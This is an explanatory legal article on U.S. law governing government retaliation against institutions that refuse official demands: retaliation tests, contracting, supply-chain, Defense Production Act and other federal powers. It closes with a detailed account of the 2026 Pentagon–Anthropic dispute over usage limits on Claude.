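# Government retaliation against AI companies and other institutions that refuse official demands

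## What government retaliation is and the legal tests for it

Government retaliation is a penalty that officials impose because a person or institution did something the law protects, such as criticising the government. In the United States the main limit on it is the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. In most disputes of this kind, officials demand something of a private institution, it refuses, and they penalise it by cancelling a contract, freezing a grant, holding up a licence or opening an investigation. Universities, news companies, technology companies, law firms and the AI developer Anthropic have all faced some version of this. In February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products after the company refused to let the Department of Defense use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare,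 according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That court ruled for Anthropic. A month later, a federal appeals court in Washington, applying a different statute, upheld a related measure against the company.

A penalty that follows a refusal may still be lawful, because much ordinary government activity looks like retaliation to the company it affects. A rule that binds every company in an industry, whatever any of them has said, also binds the outspoken ones. An agency may drop a product that cannot do the job, and even the California judge who ruled for Anthropic accepted that the Department of Defense may buy its AI from whomever it likes. Officials may enforce the law against a company that has broken it, even if they detest its politics. JURIST's *SCOTUS unanimously backs NRA on First Amendment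 ruling* (2024) reported that the Supreme Court accepts that officials may criticise beliefs forcefully in the hope of persuading others, but may not use state power "to punish or suppress disfavored expression".

Any of these actions is retaliation if the reason behind it is retaliatory. For example, an agency can write a general rule to target one critic, or drop a supplier because of an interview. Officials seldom admit to such reasons, so most of the law on retaliation is about how to prove them.

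### The First Amendment retaliation test

Federal courts in the western states use a version of the test that requires the plaintiff to prove that it did something the Constitution protects, that the official's action would deter "a person of ordinary firmness" from continuing to do it, and that the protected activity was a substantial motivating factor in the official's action. The deterrence requirement is objective, so a plaintiff who kept speaking can still meet it. To assess motive, courts look at how soon the penalty followed the speech and whether the officials had voiced opposition to it.

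If the plaintiff proves all this, the burden moves to the government, which can still win by showing that it would have done the same thing anyway. That defence comes from the case of Doyle, an untenured Ohio teacher who in 1971 phoned a radio station with the contents of his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. The school board then declined to rehire him, citing the call and some obscene gestures he had made to students. The lower courts ordered his reinstatement because the call, which they treated as protected speech, had played a "substantial part" in the decision.

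The U.S. Supreme Court vacated that ruling in *Mt. Healthy City Board of Education v. Doyle* (1977). The justices worried that a weak employee could make himself hard to dismiss by saying something controversial just before his employer decided whether to keep him. They reasoned that speaking out should leave an employee neither worse nor better off. The board should therefore have been allowed to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it would have let Doyle go even if he had not made the phone call.

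The agency must show that it would have ended the contract even without a retaliatory motive. Many government contracts let the agency end them for any reason or none, but showing that it had this right does not meet its burden.

Lawyers call this but-for causation, and a plaintiff who proves spite can still lose without it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hartman v. Moore* (2006) concerned William Moore, whose company made optical scanners for sorting mail. Moore lobbied Congress against the Postal Service's preference for a rival technology and won the argument, but the Service gave its order, worth between $250 million and $400 million, to a competitor. Postal inspectors then investigated him and, by his account, pressed a prosecutor to charge him. After six weeks of trial, the judge acquitted him for lack of evidence. Moore sued the inspectors, and the Supreme Court held that he had to prove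 there was no probable cause for the charges. It added that a bad motive does not violate the Constitution if the official would have taken the same action anyway. The Court applied much the same rule to arrests in *Nieves v. Bartlett* (2019).

Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting in *Hartman*, objected that officials with barely enough evidence could punish a critic without consequence to themselves, while federal law would not compensate the victim for legal bills or damage to their reputation. The objection has force for institutions too, because an investigation can harm them long before anyone files a charge. The majority left open whether a retaliatory investigation, on its own, violates the Constitution.

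### Employees and contractors

The government has more latitude to punish speech by people who work for it. In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), a school board had dismissed a teacher for a public letter criticising its finances. The Supreme Court weighed the teacher's interest in speaking as a citizen on matters of public concern against the board's interest, as an employer, in running an efficient service, and courts still use this balancing test.

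Nearly thirty years later, the U.S. Supreme Court extended it to companies in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas, and criticized the county commissioners in local papers and at their meetings over landfill rates and breaches of the state's open meetings law. He also ran unsuccessfully for a seat on the board. In 1991 the commissioners voted two to one to end his contract. They argued that a contractor works largely unsupervised, so the government needs someone it trusts. Umbehr answered that a contractor works at a distance, so his opinions don't disrupt anyone's office. The Court saw some merit in both arguments and held that courts could weigh them under the *Pickering* balance, deferring to the government's reasonable view of its interests as a customer.

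That deference covers only contractual power. If the county had used sovereign power against Umbehr as a citizen, the Court wrote, it would have had to show that its action was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard that governments rarely meet. The outcome of a case can therefore depend on whether the government imposed a penalty as a customer or as a sovereign. The Court declined to decide whether a company bidding for its first government contract has any such protection.

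Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, thought the subject should be left entirely to legislatures. He pointed out that all fifty states had competitive bidding laws, and that the federal contracting rules filled more than 5,000 pages and drew finer distinctions than a constitutional prohibition could. Where lawmakers had left a gap, he argued, they had decided to tolerate some favouritism.

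### Conditions on public benefits

Retaliation comes after a refusal, while the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions concerns the demand itself. Under that doctrine, the government may not require someone to give up a constitutional right in return for a public benefit.

The government can refuse someone a benefit for many reasons, but not because of their protected speech. The usual authority is *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972). Robert Sindermann taught at a Texas state college on one-year contracts and had publicly criticised its regents, who did not renew him. The Supreme Court held that he could sue even if he had no right to the job. The Court has long since abandoned the reasoning of Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1892, as a Massachusetts judge, that a policeman may have a right to talk politics but has no right to be a policeman. That reasoning would let the government attach any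 condition to a job or a contract.

Every grant and contract carries conditions, though, and most are lawful. *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013) is the leading attempt to distinguish those from the unlawful ones. Congress had required groups that took federal money for HIV and AIDS work abroad to adopt a policy explicitly opposing prostitution. The Court accepted that Congress may decide what its money pays for, but struck down the requirement because it dictated what the groups said they believed outside the funded programme.

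A contract term can be hard to place on either side of that line. An agency is defining what it wants to buy when it insists that software perform a certain task, but it goes well beyond the purchase when it insists that the seller stop publishing doubts about that task. A demand to drop a usage policy, the contract terms in which an AI developer says what its model may not be used for, has elements of both. It changes what the agency receives, but five civil liberties, legal and industry groups argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026) that it also makes the developer abandon a view it has expressed through its product.

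### Pressure through other companies

Officials can also hurt a critic indirectly, by pressuring the businesses it depends on. The legal term for this is coercion of intermediaries. The Knight First Amendment Institute used the more common word, "jawboning", in *Knight Institute Welcomes Supreme Court Decision in NRA v. Vullo*.

The founding case is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* recounts that a Rhode Island commission pressed book distributors not to carry titles it found objectionable. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but the Supreme Court still found a violation because the distributors reasonably took its notices as threats and complied for that reason.

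The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024) concerned Maria Vullo, who had ample power as head of the New York department that supervises insurers and banks. Her investigators found that Carry Guard, an insurance policy that the NRA promoted to gun owners, covered intentional crimes, which New York law forbids, and that the NRA had no licence to promote it. The department therefore had real violations to act on. But according to the NRA's complaint, Vullo also met executives of Lloyd's of London in February 2018 and told them that her department would take less interest in their unrelated infractions if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. In April, Vullo sent letters urging the companies under her supervision to review their ties with the NRA. Three insurance businesses later settled with the department, paying multimillion-dollar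 fines and promising not to provide any NRA-endorsed insurance, lawful or not.

All nine justices held that these allegations, if true, described a First Amendment violation. The test is whether someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Courts consider what authority the official had, what she wrote or said, and how the recipient reacted. The Court rejected arguments from Vullo's lawyers that the insurance violations were genuine and that she had targeted business relationships rather than speech. This is a little hard to reconcile with *Hartman*, where probable cause can defeat a claim, but the facts suggest an explanation. The unlawful insurance could explain the fines but not a ban on lawful policies.

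The justices assumed the NRA's account was true only to decide whether the suit could go ahead. The appeals court had already held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless the law was clearly established when they acted. In 2025 it dismissed the suit again, according to the notes to Wikipedia's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, so the NRA lost the case even though the justices had agreed with it on the legal principle. Plaintiffs must also trace their loss to the officials rather than to the intermediary's own choice, which the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) failed to do.

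### Winning without proving motive

The Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process limits how federal officials may publicly brand a company and shut it out. Under the "stigma-plus" rule, the company must show both damage to its reputation and the loss of some legal right or status. The Supreme Court found both in *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), where officials could post the names of excessive drinkers and nobody could then sell them liquor. In August 2026, the federal appeals court in Washington found both in the case of Hesai, which became ineligible for certain contracts after the Pentagon listed it as a "Chinese military company". Losing the chance to compete for government work on equal terms is the standard example of the "plus". A court then weighs the company's interest, the risk of a mistake under the procedure used, and the burden of providing a better one. As the U.S. District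 Court for the Northern District of California explained, officials must normally give notice, disclose their unclassified evidence and let the company answer in writing before they act. They may act first only in real urgency, for instance when a suspected terrorist group could move its money before a freeze.

The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions, provides another way to challenge retaliation. A court can set aside an agency's action as arbitrary if the agency relied on factors Congress did not intend, ignored an important part of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicted its own evidence. A court can also set aside an action if the agency exceeded its statutory power or skipped a required step. The challenger carries the burden, and judges defer to the agency, considering whether its record permitted the decision, not whether the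 decision was wise. An agency with little support in its record can lose even if it had no improper motive, though it can often try again with better reasons.

### An invented example

Suppose a company sells mapping software to the Coast Guard under a contract that comes up for renewal every year. The Coast Guard asks for a new term allowing it to share the data with any other agency. The company refuses, and its chief executive explains why in a newspaper, arguing that police could use the data to follow people without a warrant. A week later the Coast Guard lets the contract lapse.

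The article is protected speech on a matter of public concern. Losing a contract would deter an ordinary company from speaking out, and the timing suggests a motive. The outcome then depends on what the Coast Guard would have done if the company had refused and kept quiet. If the Coast Guard needed the new term and a competitor was offering it, the contract would have lapsed anyway, and the company loses even if internal emails show that officials were furious about the article.

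Now suppose the emails also show that, the day before publication, those officials agreed to renew on the old terms. Or suppose another supplier refused the same term in private and kept its contract. Either fact would seriously weaken the government's defence. The government could still invoke the *Pickering* balance, but it would have to show that the article interfered with its work badly enough to outweigh the company's right to publish, which is difficult if the article disclosed nothing secret.

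A month later the President declares the company untrustworthy and orders every federal agency to stop buying from it. The company's speech is the same as before, but the legal answer is likely to change. The refusal explains why the Coast Guard took its business elsewhere, but not why the Forest Service, which never wanted the new term, has to give up its trail maps. The government needs another reason that would have led it to impose the wider ban even without the article. A serious security flaw might be enough. The ban also looks much less like a customer's decision, so the company can argue for the stricter test that *Umbehr* reserves for sovereign power. It can also object that the government gave it no notice before declaring it untrustworthy.

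The government's position is stronger if it proves that it would have imposed the same ban on any company that refused the term, including one that had said nothing publicly. In that case the article did not cause the ban, and a retaliation claim based on the article fails, however excessive the ban. The company can still make its arguments about due process, arbitrariness and unconstitutional conditions, but to save the retaliation claim it must persuade a court that refusing was itself a protected act. *O'Hare Truck Service v. City of Northlake*, decided on the same day as *Umbehr*, offers some support. The U.S. Supreme Court sided with a towing company whose owner had refused to support the mayor's campaign. But that owner had withheld political support, and a company's refusal to sell on the government's terms is further from what courts ordinarily recognise as speech.

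## The powers federal officials can use against an institution

Real officials have many more powers than the two in that example. Congress created most of them for purposes unrelated to critics, such as keeping public money from fraudulent contractors. Each power has its own rules on who may use it, what they must prove and which court can stop them.

### Ending contracts and grants

Almost every federal contract lets the contracting officer terminate it "for convenience", meaning whenever the officer decides that doing so is in the government's interest. The contractor recovers its costs and a profit on the work it has done, but not the profit it expected on the rest. A contractor that suspects bad faith can file a claim with the same officer and then go to a board of contract appeals or to the Court of Federal Claims, a Washington court that hears money claims against the United States.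 The judges presume that officials acted in good faith, and they require something close to proof that officials specifically intended to harm the contractor.

A company that loses a chance at a new contract can file a bid protest, either at that court or at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditing arm. A protest is little help to an AI developer that sells to agencies through a cloud provider or a defence contractor. Percipient.ai, which sells computer vision software, complained that an intelligence agency and its contractor CACI had not properly evaluated its product, although a statute requires defence agencies to prefer commercial products. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled seven to four that only actual or prospective bidders may protest, according to Mondaq's *Federal Circuit Holds En Banc That Only "Actual Or Prospective Bidders Or Offerors" May Protest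 At COFC*.

Grants are even easier to end. Federal regulations let an agency terminate a grant that no longer serves "program goals or agency priorities" if the terms of the award allow it. The agency must give the recipient written reasons, but it can stop the money the same day.

The recipient then has to decide where to sue. Universities and other grant recipients used to sue mainly in federal district courts under the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows suits for relief other than money damages unless another statute forbids that relief. The government's lawyers cite the Tucker Act, which sends contract claims above $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. They say a university that wants its grant back is demanding payment under a contract, while the university says it is challenging an unlawful decision. In April 2025, in *Department of Education v. California*, five Supreme Court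 justices provisionally sided with the government in a dispute over teacher-training grants.

*NIH v. American Public Health Association* followed on 21 August 2025. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had issued internal guidance against funding work on subjects such as diversity and gender identity, and had ended grants worth about $783 million. A district judge in Boston set aside both the guidance and the terminations. The Supreme Court put his ruling on the terminations on hold, because five justices thought he probably lacked jurisdiction over them, but left his ruling against the guidance in force. Both votes were 5–4, with Justice Amy Coney Barrett casting the deciding vote in each.

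A grant recipient may therefore need two lawsuits. A district court can remove the policy without restoring the money, while the Court of Federal Claims can award damages, perhaps years later, but generally cannot order the grant restored. The Court of Federal Claims also does not hear First Amendment claims, because the amendment does not itself require the government to pay anyone. The recipient cannot safely run both cases at once, because a separate statute bars the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while a suit on substantially the same facts is pending in another court.

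Barrett accepted this as the result of how Congress had divided jurisdiction. Chief Justice John Roberts objected that a court that can judge the policy should also be able to judge the terminations that carried it out. I think Roberts had the stronger argument as a practical matter, but Barrett's position controls for now. The order was provisional, though, and the Boston judge had ruled on administrative law grounds. Institutions alleging retaliation can still argue that their claims are not contract claims, and the judge in Harvard's case accepted that argument two weeks later.

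### Suspension and debarment

Debarment shuts a company out of new contracts across the executive branch, usually for up to three years. The agency must show by a preponderance of the evidence that the company committed fraud, seriously breached a contract or did something comparable that makes it an irresponsible supplier. The company becomes ineligible as soon as the agency proposes debarment, and it has 30 days to respond. An agency can also exclude a company by suspending it, which requires only "adequate evidence" and an immediate need. The company learns of the suspension after it takes effect. District courts can review both debarments and suspensions.

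The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that other contractors also may not give a debarred company a subcontract above $45,000 without a compelling reason, unless it is for an ordinary off-the-shelf product. The regulations allow suspension and debarment only to protect the government and expressly forbid using them as punishment. If an official posts angrily about a company before debarring it, the company's lawyers can therefore use the posts to argue that the debarment was punishment.

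### Supply chain risk: Section 3252 and Section 4713

Two statutes let officials exclude a technology supplier without going through debarment. Congress passed the first version of Section 3252 of the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* in 2010 because it feared that foreign components would leave military systems open to attack. Two years later, the Pentagon's instructions described the threat as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". Section 4713 of the U.S. Code's *Title 41—Public Contracts* dates from 2018 and covers the whole executive branch. The two statutes share a structure but differ on nearly every point that matters to a supplier.

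| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | The Secretaries of Defense, the Army, the Navy and the Air Force | The head of any executive agency |
| Source of the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Feared conduct | To "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | To sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
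| Products | National security systems and information technology bought for them | Information technology and telecommunications generally, including cloud services |
| Advice needed first | Consultation with procurement officials; Pentagon regulations add a joint recommendation based on an intelligence official's risk assessment | A joint recommendation from the agency's chief acquisition and information officers, finding a "significant" risk |
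| Written findings | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same two findings, plus a statement of which purchases the exclusion covers |
| Notice to the supplier | None required beforehand | Notice of the reasons and 30 days to reply, except in urgent cases |
| Subcontractors | Officials may make a contractor for a covered system exclude the supplier | Officials may do so in any covered purchase of technology |
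| Duration | No expiry date | Annual review; the power itself ends in 2033 |
| Review | District court, with a possible bar if officials keep their reasons secret | The federal appeals court in Washington only, within 60 days |

Section 3252 does not define "adversary", but the word suggests an enemy, and "subvert" suggests hostile intent. The second definition covers "any person", which plainly includes an American company, and a company can manipulate a product without meaning harm. A developer that openly trains a model to refuse certain tasks therefore fits the second definition more easily than the first. This difference in wording is part of the reason the two federal courts disagreed about Anthropic.

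Section 4713 gives the supplier better procedural protection on paper, but an agency head who finds an "urgent national security interest" may decide first and postpone the notice. The agency must then act within 60 days, tell Congress within seven days of acting, and hear the supplier's objections as soon as practicable. In the ordinary procedure, officials must keep the notice confidential until they decide, so the statute does not provide for a public accusation before the decision.

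The appeals court can set the exclusion aside if it is unconstitutional, or on much the same grounds that courts use under the Administrative Procedure Act. But it can rely on classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

Section 3252 lets the Secretary withhold the reasons for a decision after finding that disclosing them would be more dangerous than keeping them secret. Once the Secretary does so, the statute bars review "in a bid protest before the Government Accountability Office or in any Federal court". That wording could bar only bid protests or every kind of suit. The Pentagon's standard clause, *Notice of Supply Chain Risk* (2022), also lets officials use non-public intelligence about a bidder and its suppliers.

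Each statute allows only specific steps within a purchase, such as rejecting a bid or telling a contractor not to use a certain subcontractor, and neither permits a general blacklist. In its *Order* (2026) of 8 April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, asked whether it had jurisdiction, because Congress had authorised it to review only "covered procurement actions".

A ban on a company's product can affect more work than it legally covers. Government lawyers said in the California case that defence contractors could keep using Claude on other work, and to write software for a national security system under a general licence, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, by the law firm Wiley. Under Section 4713, contractors must follow a clause that forbids using the product "as part of the performance of the contract".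 It is unclear whether that covers an accounting tool that runs on Claude, and National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) predicted that some contractors would drop Anthropic entirely. The 2018 Act also allows a wider ban. An interagency review could extend the exclusion to civilian agencies, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story.

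### The Defense Production Act

Under the Defense Production Act of 1950, the President, or a department to which he has delegated the power, can require a company to accept an order for the national defence and fill it ahead of other customers' orders. The official must find the order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, which is a low bar. The company is paid and is protected from claims by customers whose orders it delays, but it gets no hearing beforehand. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Presidents Trump and Biden both used the Act for Covid supplies, and Biden also used it during the baby formula shortage of 2022, as Courthouse News reported.

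In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without Anthropic's restrictions. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) argued in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* that whether Hegseth could have done so depends on exactly what he wanted. If the Pentagon wanted the same model under a contract without the limits, the government could say that it was ordering an existing product and that a seller's terms cannot override a defence order. Anthropic could answer that it had never sold unrestricted access, so the government was ordering something new. The Commerce Department's regulations give the company some support. They normally let a supplier reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regular terms of sale, or if the supplier does not sell the item, but the department can direct otherwise.

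Forcing a developer to retrain a model would be harder to justify, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could reply that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. A court might still reject the demand under the doctrine that officials need clear authorization from Congress to claim powers of great economic or political importance. An expert on the Act told Courthouse News that either demand would be "without precedent".

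The government's argument is plausible for contract terms but considerably weaker for retraining. This difference matters for safety commitments because removing a contract clause does not remove a refusal that the developer has trained into the model. The administration never tested the theory in court. Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the threat and chosen a supply chain risk designation instead.

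### Export controls, broadcast licences and mergers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which technology needs an export licence. It can impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately by letter, as it did with Nvidia's advanced chips in 2022. Showing controlled technology to a foreign employee inside the United States can count as an export, so a restriction can disrupt a company's research as well as its sales. The bureau needs a national security or foreign policy reason, but it does not have to give the company a hearing first. Congress exempted these decisions from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, but a company can still bring constitutional claims or argue that officials plainly exceeded the statute.

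The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses individual television and radio stations, usually for eight years, but not the national networks. To revoke a licence, it must hold a hearing and bear the burden of proof, and the station can challenge the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. The law also bars the commission from censoring broadcasts. These limits make revocation slow and unlikely to succeed as a way to punish a broadcaster.

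Mergers give the commission much more leverage. When a company that owns stations changes hands, the FCC must find that the transfer serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". No binding deadline applies, and until the commission decides there is usually no order to appeal. A buyer with loans arranged and shareholders waiting may make large concessions just to get a decision. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which review mergers for their effect on competition, have less leverage because they must persuade a court to block a merger, although their demands for documents can delay it for months.

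### Investigations and civil rights enforcement

An agency needs very little evidence to open an investigation. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to demand documents "merely on suspicion that the law is being violated", or even to assure themselves that it is not. The demand must be within the agency's authority, reasonably specific, and relevant. A company can object, but it often can't get a court to hear the objection until the agency asks the court to enforce the demand. Meanwhile, the company has to pay lawyers and answer worried customers.

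Cutting off money for civil rights violations is much harder. Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. Before ending funds under Title VI, an agency must try to secure voluntary compliance, offer a hearing and make an express finding on the record. It must then report to Congress and wait 30 days, and it may cut funds only to the programme where it found the violation. The institution can then go to court. An agency that wants to act quickly therefore has a reason to use its general power to end grants instead. One of the main questions in the university cases is whether it may do so when its stated complaint is discrimination.

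### Tax exemption and student visas

Most private universities and charities pay no federal income tax, and their donors can deduct gifts. The Internal Revenue Service can revoke an institution's tax-exempt status if it breaks the conditions. In *Bob Jones University v. United States* (1983), the Supreme Court held that an institution can also lose this status for conduct contrary to established public policy, in that case racial discrimination. Revocation normally follows an examination and an internal appeal, and the institution can then ask the Tax Court or one of two other federal courts to review the decision. Federal law makes it a crime for the President and most other senior officials to ask the service to start or stop auditing a particular taxpayer.

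The Department of Homeland Security certifies the schools that may enrol foreign students on student visas. It can withdraw certification from a school that breaks the rules, for example by failing to keep required records, but it must ordinarily give the school notice and 30 days to reply. A district court can review the decision. If certification ends, foreign students have to transfer or leave, even halfway through a degree. Applicants may look elsewhere as soon as they hear of the notice.

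### Security clearances and access to buildings

Courts defer to officials most on security clearances. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance and that outsiders should not second-guess an agency's prediction that an applicant might compromise sensitive information. The agency asks whether access is clearly consistent with national security, and resolves doubts against the applicant. It can suspend access immediately. Individuals usually get reasons and an internal appeal afterwards, and lower courts disagree about how far constitutional claims can proceed. Companies also need clearances. Anthropic spent 18 months in vetting before the Pentagon cleared it to support top secret work, so even a short-lived revocation could be hard to repair.

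Agency heads also control who may enter their buildings, and few written rules govern their decisions. A lawyer who cannot enter a federal building may struggle to represent clients there. White House reporters have some protection, because the appeals court in Washington held in *Sherrill v. Knight* (1977) that officials who deny a reporter a press pass must provide notice, a chance to respond and written reasons.

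### Announcements and threats

Officials can harm an institution before they use any of these powers. On 27 February 2026 Hegseth announced on X that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. No statute gave him that power, as the government later conceded, but law firms advised clients to reconsider their ties with the company. More than a hundred corporate customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. The formal designation followed within days, so it is hard to tell how much of this the posts alone caused.

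Courts normally review only an agency's final action, meaning one that completes its decision and has legal consequences. The government's lawyers argued that because Hegseth lacked the authority to impose the contractor ban, he could not have meant it literally. The California judge rejected this argument and treated the post as final action, noting that the Pentagon could enforce the ban quietly by not hiring contractors who ignored it. Vaguer threats are harder to challenge this way, so a company facing one would have to rely on the law against coercing intermediaries.

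### Which powers suit punishment best

The table compares the powers as they normally work. An emergency or a court order can change any of these entries.

| Power | Speed | Breadth | Proof required | Ease of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending a contract | Days | One contract | Government's interest | Slow; mostly money claims |
| Ending grants | Same day | One grant or hundreds | Change of priorities may suffice | Split between two courts |
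| Suspension and debarment | Immediate exclusion | Executive branch | Evidence of misconduct | Fairly good |
| Section 3252 | Days | National security systems | Written security findings | Fairly good unless reasons are secret |
| Section 4713 | Days if urgent, otherwise over a month | Agency technology purchases | Written security findings | One court; secret evidence |
| Defense Production Act | When the order arrives | One company's output | National defence need | Uncertain; deferential |
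| Export controls | Immediate | Foreign sales and staff | Security or foreign policy reason | Very hard |
| Revoking a broadcast licence | Often years | One station | Violation, after a hearing | Good |
| Stalling an FCC merger decision | Immediate | The whole deal | None | Hard |
| Investigation | Immediate | Whole institution | Suspicion | Limited |
| Title VI cut-off | Months | Programme at fault | Finding after a hearing | Good |
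| Revoking tax exemption | Months or years | Whole institution | Breach of tax conditions | Good, but late |
| Student visa certification | Over a month | All foreign students | Breach of the rules | Fairly good |
| Security clearances | Immediate | Classified work | Doubt is enough | Very hard |
| Public threat | Immediate | Anyone who hears it | None | Hard |

The most effective ways for an official to punish an institution are to stall a merger, suspend a clearance, restrict exports or open an investigation. Each can do harm immediately and with little proof, and the institution has trouble getting a judge to examine the official's reason. Ending grants is similarly effective against a research university, because a laboratory may close before a court with jurisdiction hears the case.

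Supply chain designations require more paperwork, but they frighten other customers and imply that the company is disloyal. For an AI developer, that may be worse than losing the government's business. Many of its largest commercial customers are also federal contractors, and they can switch to a rival's model much faster than the developer can get a ruling.

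## The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users, through the platforms of Anthropic's partners. The August 2026 ruling by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California gives the fullest account of how the relationship broke down. She drew on emails, sworn statements and the Pentagon's file, and the government did not dispute most of the facts.

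The government appeared to trust Anthropic. Besides its Top Secret clearance, the company obtained the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work in June 2025. A month later, the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement with it worth up to $200 million. In August, the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of other agencies, arranged to supply Claude to all three branches of government. Lin found no sign that anyone at the Pentagon had identified a supply chain risk in Anthropic before 2 March 2026.

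Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude through its training, through software that can detect and sometimes stop harmful use, and through a usage policy. Claude Gov has weaker protections. Its monitoring software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for the Pentagon was looser than the commercial one and allowed, for example, offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. The Pentagon policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see what the military did with the model.

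### The demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its staff. Officials told Anthropic it must first remove every usage restriction and accept an "all lawful uses" clause covering the department and its contractors. Anthropic dates the demand to September 2025 in a court filing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* (2026). Anthropic agreed to drop most restrictions but kept the two limits.

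On 9 January 2026 Hegseth made the demand general policy. In a memorandum on AI strategy, he dismissed "Utopian Idealism" in a heading and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every Pentagon contract for AI services. Because the rule applied to all suppliers, it is hard to call the demand itself retaliation. Any claim of retaliation has to rest on what officials did after Anthropic refused.

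Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the refusal in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who negotiated for the Pentagon. On surveillance, the company argued that AI allows things existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. On weapons, it argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for a task where a mistake could be so grave. Amodei wrote on 15 January that the limits came from knowledge of how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. The company's objection was also partly moral, since it told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". More capable models would weaken the weapons argument but might well strengthen the surveillance argument.

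Michael replied that the limits were unnecessary. He told CBS News on 26 February that federal law and Pentagon policy already prohibit both uses, and that "you have to trust your military to do the right thing", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026).

If that were all, the limits would hardly have restricted the military, and it would be difficult to explain why either side fought so hard over them. Part of the explanation is that an "all lawful uses" clause leaves the government to decide what the law allows. The two sides also seem to have disagreed about a specific practice. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) cited an unnamed source who said Michael's last offer would have required Anthropic to allow the collection or analysis of data on Americans, including their locations, web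 browsing and financial information bought from data brokers. If the source was right, the Pentagon wanted to be able to do something that it considered lawful and that Anthropic considered mass surveillance.

Both sides stayed polite in their emails, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. In public they were blunter. In January Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against the abuse of AI by democracies, and he discussed the subject with the *New York Times* on 12 February. News reports quoted Hegseth saying that the department would not use AI models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

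### The ultimatum and the posts

Amodei and Hegseth met on 24 February. According to Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised those concerns. He did not suggest that Claude was unsafe or insecure. The government did not dispute Heck's account.

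Hegseth then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, anyone affiliated with it, or any other agency, or he might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin thought these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated it as essential. The threats could be consistent if Hegseth considered Claude indispensable but unreliable, but he had not mentioned any problem with reliability.

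Amodei answered publicly on 26 February. He accepted that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions, and wrote that Anthropic had never objected to any particular operation. But he said the company "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted.

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump posted on Truth Social that a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" would not dictate how the military fights. He ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that relied on it. He also threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during the phase-out.

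A little over an hour later, Hegseth accused Anthropic on X of "arrogance and betrayal" and of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. He directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, banned military contractors from dealing with it, and told it to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. According to Axios, Michael was on the phone offering Anthropic a deal as Hegseth posted.

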